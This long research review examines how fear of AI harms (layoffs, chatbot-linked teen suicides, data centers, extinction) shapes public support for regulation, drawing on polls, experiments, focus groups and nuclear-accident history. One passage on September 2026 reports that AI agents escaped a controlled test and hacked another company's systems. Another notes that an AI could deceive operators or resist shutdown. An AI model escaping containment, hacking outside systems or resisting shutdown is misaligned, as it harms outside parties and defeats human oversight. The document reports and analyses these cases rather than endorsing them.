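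Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such campaigns could achieve only minor reforms, such as age limits for chatbots. A larger problem is that their highest-scoring theme, layoffs, is a poor match for safety measures. Safety tests would not save the payroll clerk's job, so people angry about layoffs may ask for retraining or a tax on automation instead. Harm to children is a more promising theme, because a test before release could catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

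There are also good reasons to talk plainly about extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the probability at which it deserves serious discussion. The danger could still be large even if audiences find other subjects more compelling. Campaigners who believe that AI could kill everyone but talk only about jobs would be hiding their main reason for wanting regulation, and voters who later discovered this might feel misled.

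Some policies are hard to justify without citing the risk of extinction. Deepfakes, for example, are a poor argument for halting development of the most powerful systems, because people can make them with much weaker ones. Someone who has heard only about everyday harms will therefore lack the main argument for a halt. And if Hoes and Gilardi are right, hearing about extinction does not make people care less about everyday harms.

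A movement may also need a few committed people more than mild approval from many. Suppose one message makes 30 people in 100 slightly more favourable to regulation, while another turns two into regular volunteers and leaves the other 98 unmoved. The first would probably score higher in a message test, but the second might produce more letters and meetings. None of these experiments followed participants long enough to test this.

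Protest turnout also does not settle whether fear of extinction draws only small crowds. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, but PauseAI UK, which campaigns on extinction risk, organized it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms. PauseAI UK says that the two groups were represented in equal numbers.

Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, told Transformer that one lesson from the climate movement is the value of varied tactics. The experiments seem to support that lesson more than a rule against mentioning extinction. Most people find other harms more compelling, but extinction messages can raise concern, and in Roniger's study they also raised support for regulation. A campaigner who speaks to parents about chatbots can use a different message from a scientist who explains to legislators how people could lose control of AI.

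### Messengers and political parties

People may also judge a warning by who gives it. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that the sources Americans trust for guidance on AI safety include international bodies, independent technology journalists, and AI researchers at universities and non-profit organizations. One in five Americans trust nobody. People who knew little about what AI can do were more likely than others to rely on the companies that make it. However, a warning from a source people say they trust may not change their minds.

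Researchers could test this by attributing the same warning to different speakers. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) contains the raw data from such an experiment with 635 Chinese adults. Participants read about AI risks in information attributed to scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or AI itself. The experiment also varied whether the risk was visible, so there were twelve groups of about 53 people. Even a comparison of two sources, with about 106 people for each, could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is much larger than most effects in this field. The outcomes include fear of AI, trust in it and the credibility of the information, but not support for regulation.

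Political parties could matter more than any of these messengers, but most of the evidence comes from surveys. PsyPost describes one by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2026. They asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect jobs, prices and product quality, and whether it would assist workers or replace them. They used a statistical model to sort people into four groups by their pattern of answers. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to prevent or delay job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some automated systems.

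These beliefs also matched people's party preferences, and Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit the divisions. That is plausible, but no one in the survey saw a politician's message. People may hold a belief about AI because their party does, or their older views about business and labour may shape both their choice of party and what they think of AI. The division over AI's economic effects may not extend to safety rules, which most Democrats and most Republicans support.

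*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) has the same limitation. It finds that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats favour four kinds of moderation of AI systems, including measures for safety and against bias, more than other people do. The paper attributes this to signals from party leaders, whose statements follow the same pattern. But those signals don't explain why women were also more favourable than men, especially to safety measures. The paper suggests that women are more exposed to online harassment and misrepresentation. This vulnerability could also explain some of the differences between parties if women are more likely than men to support the Greens and the Democrats.

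The experiment by Battiston and colleagues comes closer to testing how politicians can influence opinion, and it gives little support to the prediction of a partisan split. The speeches mostly weakened people's existing opinions. The optimistic speech reduced demand for government intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, while the pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Of those who later signed a Change.org petition, 52 percent chose a balanced petition, 36 percent a pessimistic one and 12 percent an optimistic one.

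The exceptions were the over-65s, people outside work and education, and workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. Within these groups, the speeches pushed people towards petitions on opposite sides. The researchers compared many subgroups, so some of these results may be due to chance. But if the result for exposed workers is real, the people with the most at stake may also be the easiest to divide.

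The politician in the experiment was invented, so participants had no reason to agree or disagree out of loyalty. A real leader might have a very different effect. Researchers could test this by describing the same safety standard to everyone, but telling some people that Donald Trump supports it, others that leading Democrats do, and the rest nothing about its supporters. If Republicans' support changed sharply depending on who they were told supported the standard, the agreement between the parties in current polls would depend heavily on what their leaders say in future.

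## Interviews, focus groups and open-ended answers

Pollsters and experimenters decide in advance which dangers and policies people will consider. In interviews and focus groups, people supply more of the reasoning themselves, so it is easier to see which of the payroll clerk's premises they use.

### Why fear for a job often stays private

*On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025) draws on focus groups and a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Trippenbach and colleagues report that focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

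As in the clerk example, they accepted that AI could cost them their jobs and that this would hurt them. They did not accept the third premise, that they could not protect themselves alone, so they had no reason to seek a law. A more frightening forecast might only have led them to take a training course.

People can think retraining is their own responsibility without thinking it will work. Ron Theusch, the 58-year-old truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, pictured "a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate around the clock. A driver who expects that and believes finding other work is his responsibility alone may simply worry more.

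For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of them students, who sell design, programming, marketing and writing through platforms such as Upwork. He recruited them through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups, and asked whether AI had affected their work and how it might change freelancing. Twenty-one used AI in their own work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work.

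Eleven of those 16 thought the replacement was happening to someone else: beginners, people who did only basic tasks, or people in other lines of work. "So whom will AI replace?" asked a 26-year-old who runs a marketing agency. "Those who cannot do anything." A web developer thought AI had been very bad for graphic designers, but four of the seven people in design and media who saw replacement also thought it was happening to someone else. These answers illustrate the personal–societal gap. Some of these people may be right, since an expert is probably safer than a beginner.

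Ten of the 30 said that AI forced them to change or update their skills. Hasan compares updating skills to buying insurance and argues that it may not protect them, because competitors and clients have the same tools. One freelancer recalled an unwritten rule in his community that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. He said people now did it for one, two or three dollars, and he blamed first inexperienced freelancers and then template websites and AI. Another said that clients justified lower offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too."

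A designer whose price falls from five dollars to one has to sell five times as many logos to earn the same amount. Learning to use AI may therefore protect one freelancer but do little for freelancers as a group, which is a good reason to want a collective remedy like the five-dollar minimum, though that one collapsed. Hasan asked about work, not regulation, so the interviews do not show whether the freelancers would have wanted a government to step in. None of them said their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

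People think some AI problems are for others to solve. In a public dialogue on future skills for the UK government, participants expected it to become harder to tell what AI had made. They generally thought that producers should have to label such material, rather than consumers having to learn to spot it. Few people have ever had to check whether a video of a politician is real, so they may not see this as their duty in the way they see retraining, which is familiar and which many have done.

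### Respect, and whose side AI is on

Respect and replaceability came up often in Seismic's focus groups. Because American unemployment was only 4.2 percent at the time, Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people were worried about their dignity and the quality of their jobs as well as about having one. The unemployment figure is weak evidence for this, because someone with a job today can fear losing it in five years. But people do describe losses that have little to do with pay. Neither unemployment benefits nor safety tests would restore the recognition lost by a Colombian quoted in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, who had once been "recognized as an excellent writer in Spanish" and now asked why anyone would bother.

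Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that most people see AI as part of an economy and a political system that already make their lives harder and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. The evidence for this is partly indirect. Richer people are more optimistic about AI, and other research finds that they also trust institutions more. Respondents also described AI as something that happens to them.

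Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* combines five focus groups with a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults. "It's for those people up there, it's not for us," said Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire. Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, expected companies to make ordinary people dependent on AI and then "cut corners so they don't have to pay anyone's salaries". In the survey, 68 percent thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10 percent thought it would benefit the working or middle class.

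Such reasons fall between self-interest and sociotropic concern. Diane's "us" includes herself and people she has never met, but not the rich. A questionnaire with only "you" and "society" as options has none that fits this answer. She might tick "society" because she is thinking of other people, or "you" because she belongs to the group she expects to lose.

Ethnic minority respondents in Diffusion's survey were less hostile to AI than White British respondents, though one might expect the opposite if grievance came mainly from disadvantage. Thirty percent were excited about AI, compared with 17 percent of White British respondents, and 31 percent trusted the government to manage it, compared with 16 percent. They were somewhat less likely to want strong regulation (79 percent compared with 86 percent). Some of this may reflect differences in age or in how many live in London, where people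 of all backgrounds are more enthusiastic. These results are also compatible with Black respondents' greater concern about facial recognition in policing, because people can like some uses of AI, such as chatbots, and fear others.

### From grievance to rules, or to giving up

Someone who thinks the system is rigged might demand rules against those who rigged it, or might decide that any rules would be rigged too. Diffusion's survey suggests that many people want rules despite that suspicion. Eighty-five percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 80 percent distrusted the government's ability to control it, so at least 65 percent held both views.

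Participants who worked in or near government described the problem most sharply. Rory, a clinician in the National Health Service, said that the Labour government's position on AI "was written by the tech industry that they're regulating". Chioma, a policy researcher, agreed that government was failing but didn't think people should give up on it. She argued that only government can make rules, so "we have to demand that government become capable of making the rules". She was answering the doubt that keeps many people from accepting the clerk's fourth premise. But a care worker with the same doubts, who doesn't think about policy for a living, might not reach her conclusion.

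Diffusion argues that this doubt also affects which party worried voters move to. Among people leaving Labour, those who still trust the state to act move to the Greens, while those who no longer do move to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. The pattern is plausible, though voters who distrust the state could prefer Reform for many reasons unrelated to AI.

How people explain AI also affects whether they see a role for rules. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, has studied these explanations for several years. Its *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021) describes 25 two-hour interviews from October 2020. A marketing firm recruited participants who varied in age, income, ethnicity and politics, though only one had no education beyond high school. Interviewers first asked broad questions about technology, then turned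 to AI in policing, child welfare or health care. Later research included 100 short interviews and six group sessions with 36 people in all.

The first three rows of the table draw on FrameWorks' findings and the other studies here. The last column gives the response that each explanation most naturally suggests, though people do not always respond that way.

| Explanation of AI | Who or what is to blame | Likely response |
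|---|---|---|
| A neutral tool that some people misuse | Criminals and careless users | Punish the culprits |
| A rival to human beings, as in science fiction | AI itself | Alarm, with little idea of what anyone could do |
| A product for sale | Nobody, or the price | Buy a better one, if you can afford it |
| A company's project | Its makers and owners | Liability, outside oversight, limits on the companies |
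| Something that happens to ordinary people | The economy, or those in charge | Resignation, or a protest vote |

People who blame AI's harms on "bad actors" can still want regulation. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) argues that this explanation weakens demand for regulation, because if AI itself is objective, the sensible response is to stop those people and leave the industry alone. But a person who fears that criminals will use AI to design weapons has an excellent reason to want systems tested before they are sold. Quinnipiac's September poll implies that at least 38 percent of Americans feared human misuse more than autonomous AI agents and still supported independent safety standards. When Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) collected Americans' own reasons for calling AI unsafe, the main ones included malicious use, insufficient regulation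 and inaccurate information.

Blaming companies leads to rules more directly, because a regulator can identify a company and fine it. Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the president's approach was to "allow these companies to do whatever they want". She was complaining that nobody was in charge, which she could also have said about banks or chemical plants, and she did not mention any harm to herself.

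### What becomes of the takeover story

The FrameWorks Institute's interviewees often saw AI as opposed to people and far more independent of them than it was. In a later test, 250 Americans recruited online defined AI in their own words. Four themes stood out: AI mimics human intelligence, humans create it, it is computation, and it is a sentient, autonomous being. Each participant then read one of five short definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. FrameWorks reported that 21 percent said this had changed their understanding.

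One definition included the statement that AI lacks human-like awareness or consciousness. In the group sessions and interviews, people who had argued that AI could one day "take over" seemed reassured by this and began to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control. FrameWorks recommends the definition partly because of this effect, since it wants to draw attention to biased data and the harm it does to poor and minority communities.

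But the definition does not justify the reassurance, because an AI system could copy itself, deceive its operators or resist being switched off without being aware of anything, just as a virus can kill people without wanting to. Participants who feared a conscious machine had a real concern but a poor argument for it. The researchers removed that argument but learned little about how people would respond to a better one. The sessions also took place between 2022 and 2024, before the public warnings about rogue AI agents.

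*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 some parents were wondering whether AI could end humanity before their children grew up. One of them, Molly Kinder, came across apocalyptic warnings about AI while walking home. The reporter was looking for frightened parents, so the article can't be used to estimate how common this fear is. It does suggest that extinction can become personal when parents picture their own child not reaching adulthood. Participants in Seismic's focus groups talked about a different danger to children, returning repeatedly to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots.

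### Eighty thousand interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether it could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could count towards several.

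The most common worry was unreliability, at 27 percent, followed by jobs and the economy at 22 percent and loss of human autonomy at 22 percent. Fifteen percent raised governance problems, such as a lack of laws and unclear liability, and 7 percent raised existential risk. Eleven percent had no concerns.

In the same months, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, using YouGov's panel. These respondents marked the harms that concerned them on a list of 20 possible harms.

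| Worry | Raised in interviews with Claude users worldwide | Marked on a list by Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22% | 64% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 14% | 52% |

Some of the difference is because Claude users like AI more than most people do. But more than half of the Americans who used AI every day at work also marked job loss, so most of the difference probably comes from showing people a list. People who are reminded of a danger can sincerely say it worries them, even if they would never have brought it up. The same applies to regulation. In the survey, 71 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, while few interviewees mentioned governance unprompted.

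The interviewer's questions also shaped the answers. If people have just described a chatbot that handles all their paperwork and are then asked what would run contrary to that vision, they will naturally think of a chatbot that gets the paperwork wrong rather than of extinction, although extinction would run contrary to it too. The 7 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many users fear extinction.

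The interviews offer some evidence about vulnerability. About 18 percent of interviewees discussed economic displacement as a harm. Roughly a quarter of them had experienced or seen it, and the rest expected it. Anthropic found this worry spread fairly evenly across types of job, which would be surprising if people were mainly judging their own risk. However, the job categories are broad, and some groups' experiences stood out. Among freelance creative workers, 23 percent described economic gains from AI and 17 percent described insecurity because of it. The displacement of artists was also one of the few topics people were pessimistic about in Anthropic's earlier interviews with 1,250 workers, scientists and creative professionals.

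The disabled users in the published quotations mostly benefited from AI. A mute person in Ukraine built a text-to-speech program with Claude's help, and an American tradesworker with a learning disorder finally learned to code. People whom AI has harmed, for example by wrongly denying them a benefit, are less likely to have a Claude account. Researchers at FrameWorks introduced a case of this kind to some of their group participants, in which software used benefit records to predict which children would enter foster care and so might wrongly single out disabled parents.

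### Citizens who deliberate

In deliberative studies, participants get information about an issue and time to discuss it together before researchers ask their opinions. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The organizers compared the two groups with control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively.

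A control group matters because participants' opinions may change for reasons other than deliberation. For example, if support for requiring companies to explain their decisions rose from 60 to 75 percent among participants and from 60 to 65 percent in the control group, deliberation would account for about 10 points of the 15-point rise among participants.

Citizens' assemblies also ask participants for recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They considered bias, accuracy, the environmental impact of data centers and how AI could improve services. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

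These residents had little trouble thinking of public remedies, unlike the people in Seismic's focus groups. But the county had invited them to say what it should do, which implied that it could do something, an assumption that Seismic's participants lacked. The assembly shows that ordinary people can write rules for AI when asked, but not that they would have thought of rules while worrying about their jobs at home. The residents were also discussing local government's own use of AI, over which a county has far more control than it has over an AI company in California.

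### How common a line of reasoning is

Small studies are good at discovering arguments. If 5 percent of the public reasons in a certain way, the chance that at least one of 25 randomly chosen interviewees will do so is

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72 percent.

Interviews and focus groups are bad at measuring how common a view is. Eleven of Hasan's 16 freelancers is 69 percent, but even if the 16 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 89 percent. Because focus-group participants influence one another, 36 people in six groups may be closer to six independent observations than to 36. FrameWorks accepts that its interviews show how people think but not how many think that way, and it stops interviewing when new conversations reveal no new patterns.

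Researchers sometimes use a survey to estimate how common a view from interviews or focus groups is, but the survey has to ask about that same view. Diffusion calls its 68 percent the "quantitative shadow" of what its focus groups said. The figure shows that most people expect the rich to benefit from AI, but not that most share Kirstie's theory that companies are deliberately making people dependent.

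Diffusion also says that participants in every group raised this inequality unprompted. Yet Mira gave one of its most striking quotations, "Not us. Just the billionaires", when asked who would benefit. Questions about who benefits lead people to talk about billionaires, just as questions about how they are preparing for AI at work lead them to talk about retraining. Seismic's participants might have talked more about politics if the moderator had asked what the government should do about layoffs.

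Researchers also decide what an answer means. Hasan used a language model to sort 96 answers and then changed its coding of six, but no second person checked his judgments. Someone else might have thought "basic tasks are gone" referred to the speaker's own lost income rather than other people's work.

Even an accurate record of what people say may not show why they hold their views. A man who says retraining is his own responsibility may be repeating what a manager told him, or may find that answer less humiliating than asking for help. If his employer later dismissed half the department, he might realize that he had already wanted a law before the dismissals.

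## What people did after real events

If danger makes people support regulation, their opinions and behaviour should change after events that make the danger real. Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Focusing events frighten people far more than a few minutes of reading in an experiment, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to them. The longest record of what follows them comes from nuclear technology.

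### Three nuclear accidents

Three accidents at nuclear power stations alarmed people around the world: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018) compare their effects in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*. They measured support for nuclear power as

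acceptance = favour ÷ (favour + oppose),

which leaves out people with no opinion. The median fall was about three times as large after Chernobyl as after Three Mile Island, and twice as large as after Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because they had polls from 11 countries for the first accident, 17 for the second and 32 for the third. In a regression covering 23 countries, acceptance was about 0.09 lower after Fukushima. A country where 52 of every 100 people with an opinion had been in favour would have ended up with 43.

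A fall in support after an accident is not always due to the accident. American support for nuclear power had been declining since the mid-1970s, and Bauer and colleagues cite Rosa and Dunlap's 1994 review of polls as evidence that the Three Mile Island accident reinforced this decline instead of starting it. In France and Sweden, opinion became more favourable after the same accident.

If fear for themselves drove people's reactions, those living closest to an accident should have changed their minds most. Two studies of the same survey disagree about whether this happened after Fukushima. In *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) studied 42 countries and found that support for nuclear power fell more in those farther from Japan. In *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) used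 a method that allows for similarities between people in the same country, and found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan. Across their 41 countries, support fell from 51 to 46.5 percent, with drops of 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea. But the effect of distance disappeared when they left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. The largest fall, 19 points, was in Iraq, thousands of kilometres from the reactor.

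Even the reaction of Japan's neighbours has two possible explanations. People there may have feared radiation from Fukushima or started to worry about reactors in their own countries, some of which face similar earthquake and tsunami risks.

Chernobyl provides better evidence about personal fear, because some people within the same country were more exposed than others. Bauer and colleagues describe a 1989 review by Verplanken, which found that attitudes changed more in areas where fallout landed, and among pregnant women and farmers in Sweden. The women and farmers had particular reasons to fear for a child or a livelihood. Even so, only a minority of people reported changing what they ate.

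Depending on a dangerous industry can also make people more favourable to it. Latré and colleagues cite research on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. After the spill, people in regions that depended on the oil industry became more positive about drilling than people in other regions. Those in the oil-dependent regions apparently feared losing the industry more than they feared another spill.

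### How long the effects lasted

After Chernobyl, European support for nuclear power recovered but remained below its earlier level, according to Bauer and colleagues. After Fukushima, support improved in 21 of 24 countries between April 2011, the month after the accident, and a later Ipsos MORI poll reported by NS Energy. It fell further in Japan, Poland and Spain.

In the United States, net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) rose by 36 points, leaving 66 percent in favour. If everyone had to choose a side, as the even split in France suggests, American support rose from about 48 percent. This may explain why GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011), which reports a survey from July to September 2011, notes how little Fukushima had affected opinion in Britain and the United States. A brief fall in spring could have partly reversed by then.

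Some of the initial fall may not have been real. The survey that both Kim and Latré used asked people what they had thought before the nuclear accident only after it had happened, and just after reminding them of it and the earthquake. Bauer and colleagues found that changes based on such recollections were larger than those between successive polls.

People's explanations for their views can mislead too. *Public Opinion Influenced By Fukushima-Daiichi, Says Global Survey* (Dalton, 2011) reported that in May 2011, 66 percent of South Korean opponents of nuclear power said they had decided to oppose it because of Fukushima, compared with 16 percent of Polish opponents. But South Korea had few opponents before the accident, so any new ones would make up a larger share of the total. If 13 in 100 people were opposed and 12 more joined them, as Latré and colleagues' figures imply, nearly half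 of all opponents would be new. In a country where 50 in 100 were already opposed, the same 12 would make up less than a fifth.

A shift in opinion that fades from the polls may still affect how people react to the next accident. In 11 countries with data on both accidents, those that reacted more strongly to Chernobyl also reacted more strongly to Fukushima 25 years later (correlation 0.84). Bauer and colleagues attribute this to cultural memory. Lasting differences between countries, such as the strength of their anti-nuclear movements, could also explain the pattern.

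### Fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is a closer parallel to human extinction from AI than a reactor accident, because it could kill almost everyone and individuals can do little to protect themselves. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1987) reviewed American surveys and found that the typical person expected to die in such a war and supported a nuclear weapons freeze by both superpowers, but seldom worried about war and did nothing to prevent it.

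*The Threat of Nuclear War* (Tyler and McGraw, 1983) compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who prepare to live through a disaster. Both groups took the danger seriously, but activists tended to believe that citizens could help prevent a war, while survivalists thought they could survive one. Belief that action works was a better guide to activism than personal fear, as protection motivation theory would suggest. However, people may also gain confidence in protest by taking part in it.

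In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York for a nuclear freeze, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that voted on them. Two years later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states. Many Americans evidently supported the freeze without making it a condition of their vote for president.

About 100 million Americans watched the television film *The Day After*, set in Kansas, in November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it mobilized the public, citing a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak. But the film cannot have created the freeze movement, whose largest demonstration had taken place 17 months earlier. *Before and After The Day After* (Adams and colleagues, 1986) compared surveys from before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in opinion on nuclear policy. Many viewers already supported a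 freeze, and the film offered no remedy to the others. It may have had more effect through Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from turning to his family.

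Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until stories about AI and suicide became prominent in late August 2025. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a statement on extinction risk by leading researchers and an international summit had not noticeably raised them. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout.

Search data has an advantage over polls because no pollster prompts people to search. But search-trend charts usually don't show how many people searched. They set the busiest period at 100 and show the others as a share of it. If people made 100,000 searches in the busiest week, a week with 400 would appear as zero. So searches before a peak can look negligible even if thousands of people were making them each month.

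The timing is also weak evidence that the deaths caused the rise. In the same weeks, Colorado's legislature was debating whether to delay its AI law, and technology investors announced a large political fund to fight strict AI rules. American students were also returning to school, and some may have looked up regulation for essays. If a teenager's death was enough to make people look up regulation, one might expect a similar rise in October 2024, when Garcia's lawsuit received wide coverage. Perhaps the Raine case had more effect because far more families used ChatGPT, or because it was not the first such death people had heard about.

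The search data also doesn't show who was searching. A search for "AI regulation" might come from a mother worried about her own son or a retired teacher worried about other people's children. A comparison with searches for "ChatGPT parental controls" would show how many people were looking for something they could do at home. If those searches rose much more than searches for "AI regulation", most frightened parents were probably treating the danger as a private problem.

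The bereaved parents' own actions are easier to interpret. On September 16, 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Although their lawsuits could bring them damages, a new law could not protect the sons they had lost, so they were asking for protection mainly for other people's children. They did this because of a harm they had suffered themselves.

In October 2025, California adopted a companion chatbot law that Garcia had supported. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and it allows people harmed by violations to sue. The bill's sponsor had introduced it in January, before Adam Raine died, so the public reaction in August could have helped it pass but did not prompt it. The day Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have limited children's access to such chatbots.

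Companies also changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped allowing minors to have open-ended conversations with its characters that November. Fear of further lawsuits may explain these changes just as well as public opinion does.

These events suggest that personal harm can affect policy even when few people feel endangered. A few bereaved parents can give evidence, bring lawsuits and hold legislators' attention, even if other worried parents do no more than check their children's phones. But the parents who testified are a small and unusual group. Others who lost children may have wanted privacy or may not have blamed a chatbot.

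The resulting rules are also narrow. A procedure for suicidal users makes a chatbot safer for a lonely teenager, but it does not require anyone to test whether a more powerful system could escape human control. California's law on companion chatbots therefore does not require the broader testing that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for.

### The votes on data centers

On midterm election day, November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures concerning data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

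Opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, though they also complained about noise. All of these are easier to observe than the behaviour of an AI system, and some affect only the people who live nearby. Many voters were also at the polls anyway, so marking one more box took almost no extra effort.

A resident could easily have a selfish reason to vote against a data center. Suppose the company has a 70 percent chance of building it without a restriction and a 10 percent chance with one. The noise would bother one household as much as losing $300 a year, while the center's taxes would save that household $100 a year. The restriction is then worth

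(0.7 − 0.1) × ($300 − $100) = $120 a year

to the household.

The same reasoning works less well for electricity bills. If the company builds the data center 20 miles away on the same grid, the town avoids the noise but may still pay more for electricity. A vote to keep bills down makes more sense as part of a wider campaign than as protection for one town. The reasoning is even weaker for AI safety, since the company can train the same system elsewhere. Someone who voted against a data center because they feared human extinction must have hoped that many towns would do the same, or just wanted to protest.

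Some voters may well have had such motives. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centers had become prominent in major political races while fears of AI escaping human control were growing. A person who distrusts AI companies and has no other way to vote on them can at least vote against a local data center. The AI Policy Institute's June survey provides some evidence for this: support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the alternative was a data center with safety rules. But respondents could have understood "safety" as protection from pollution or fire.

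Concern about the environment also extends beyond people who live near data centers. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18. The share who expected AI to harm the country's environment over the next 20 years had risen sharply, driven by young adults. This is a judgment about risk to society, which people can make without living near a data center.

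The ballots therefore combine votes from at least three groups. Some people had already suffered from the noise or cost of existing centers. Others feared what a proposed center would do to their street or their bills, and a third group wanted to protect the environment, their neighbours or humanity. Because ballots are secret, the totals do not show how large each group was. Researchers could compare precincts at different distances from a proposed site. Opposition concentrated around the site would point to self-interest, while equally strong opposition across the county would suggest broader motives. Researchers could also ask the same residents about a warehouse with similar noise and water use, which would help show whether AI mattered to them.

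The industry's near-total defeat also makes data centers look more unpopular nationally than they are, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. Places that welcomed a data center may never have held a vote. As with oil drilling, towns that rely on one for jobs or tax revenue might even defend it more strongly after complaints elsewhere.

### The warnings of September 2026

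In September 2026, news about the dangers of AI was mostly about harm that had not yet happened. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at the company, estimated a more than 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe within a decade. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test during the summer and hacked into another company's systems. Leaders of AI companies called for slower development.

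In a poll that ended on September 20, 69 percent of Americans polled said they had followed news of the companies' calls for slower development and more oversight, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with newer ones, broken down by political ideology. The table shows these polls alongside two others that repeated a question.

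| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
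| Navigator Research: AI is among the top five issues | 11% (August 2026) | 21% (October 2026) |

The Reuters figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March, but with only 1,277 respondents in September, a three-point rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac described its result as "little changed" since March. Only Navigator's figure clearly rose over these weeks, and it measures salience, not perceived danger.

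This reaction is smaller than one might expect, since events tend to change opinion most on issues that people had paid little attention to. Part of the reason may be that the Reuters and Quinnipiac questions were not about the danger described in the warnings. Someone newly convinced that AI could kill everyone in 2035 could still think that it does society no harm today. Quinnipiac asked a separate question about human survival, but there is no earlier result to compare it with.

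YouGov's question does concern extinction, but its two readings are three years apart, and the rise began long before September 2026. Later in 2025, YouGov had already found more concern about the end of the human race than in March of that year, and more people expecting AI to be bad for society. But over the same months, the share who thought AI would reduce jobs in their own industry fell.

Personal vulnerability also does not easily explain the difference between liberals and conservatives, since extinction would kill both. Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have made some conservatives reluctant to express alarm and some liberals more eager to. Liberals may also have become more distrustful of the people who run AI companies. Either explanation fits the theory of symbolic attitudes better than it fits self-interest.

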